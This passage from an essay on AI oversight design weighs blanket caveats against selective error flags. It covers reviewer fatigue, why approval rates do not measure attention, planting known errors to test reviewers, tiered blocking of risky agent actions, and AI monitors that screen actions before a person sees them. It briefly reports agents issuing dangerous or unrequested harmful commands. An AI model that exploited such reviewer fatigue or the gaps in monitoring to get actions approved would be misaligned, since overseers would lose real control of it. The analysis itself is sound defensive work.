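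*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents, using a model of a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. The study did not involve human reviewers, so it can't show how many requests a real person could handle before safety declined.

### The case for a caveat on everything

A caveat on every answer is sometimes the right choice. New users may not know that a fluent answer can be wrong, and they haven't yet learned how often it happens. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 19% of users said they had received no inaccurate answers in the past month, and some of them had probably received one without noticing. A single clear notice could warn users of this risk, and repeating it is less useful once they have read it. But a caveat on each answer can also reach someone who is sent a copy of the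 answer and never saw the notice.

The law may also require an assistant to show a notice on every medical answer. The developer can still make that notice passive and give specific flags a different appearance, since users may otherwise confuse the two.

The case for a caveat is stronger if the model can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Its flags would then be little better than random, so users would find no more errors per check than with a caveat, and they might trust unflagged answers without good reason. A caveat would at least describe the uncertainty accurately.

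This argument depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its errors, which a developer can test on questions with known answers. The result may differ by subject. If an assistant's confidence predicts errors on physics problems but not on drug doses, it could flag only the physics answers in which it has low confidence and put a warning on every answer about doses.

When a mistake could be catastrophic, it may be worth checking every output. The organisation then needs someone with the time to do it, and putting a warning on each output doesn't give anyone more time.

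### Design lessons and how well the evidence supports them

The best-supported lesson is that approval rates don't measure attention. When most requests are harmless, careful and careless reviewers will both approve most of them, and OpenAI's example suggests that this is often the case. Developers should instead measure how many known errors people catch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors in an agent's output, and Anthropic's test shows that this can be done without running anything dangerous. For answers about medicine or law, the developer would have to use volunteers who know that some answers may be false, and knowing this might make them more careful than usual.

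Developers also have good reason not to use people's approvals as the only evidence of what is safe. Hospitals have the same problem with filters that learn from overrides. A filter that learned from the approvals of Anthropic's testers would have treated 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as acceptable. This reasoning is strong enough without a trial, although approvals can still be useful alongside independent judgements.

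The evidence for flagging selectively is good but indirect. A warning on every answer can't help users choose between answers, and people in laboratory studies responded more to alarms that were more often true. However, the experiments on hedges and confidence labels did not compare selective flags with flags on every answer over months of use, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Selective flagging also helps only if the flags predict errors.

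There is moderate support for removing the cause of needless requests. OpenAI advises organisations whose agents trigger too many mundane reviews to adjust the sandbox first, so that common safe tasks no longer need review. Similar corrections helped Nationwide Children's cut its interruptions, but it is much less certain that people then pay more attention to the remaining warnings.

The evidence for matching a warning's form to the stakes is also moderate. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless and higher-risk ones should stop for review, which is essentially tiering. The hospital comparisons can't show that tiering itself raised acceptance. The warfarin trial is better evidence that a block can change behaviour, but the block also delayed needed treatment. A developer should therefore block only actions that are serious and hard to reverse,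 and give users a quick way to override a mistaken block.

Flags should also give people something specific to check, and Manzey and colleagues' experiments support this fairly well. An agent's flag could list the files a command would delete, and a flag on an answer could show the relevant passage from a source, which several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred to a bare link. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly.

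Using a second AI system to review actions before a person sees them is promising, but most of the evidence comes from companies that sell such systems. Anthropic's automated check caught far more of the planted commands than its testers did. Among real sessions that its safety system had already flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users chose which mode to work in, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may not be due to auto mode. In OpenAI's example, only three of the 10,000 actions led to a request to the user. People can give each request much more attention when there are three than when there are 720, though they may be out of practice at reviewing them.

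Managing fatigue through work schedules has the weakest support. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. That might help if overload is the main cause of missed errors. But if people approve requests because they have learned that nearly all are harmless, they will probably keep approving them after a rest.
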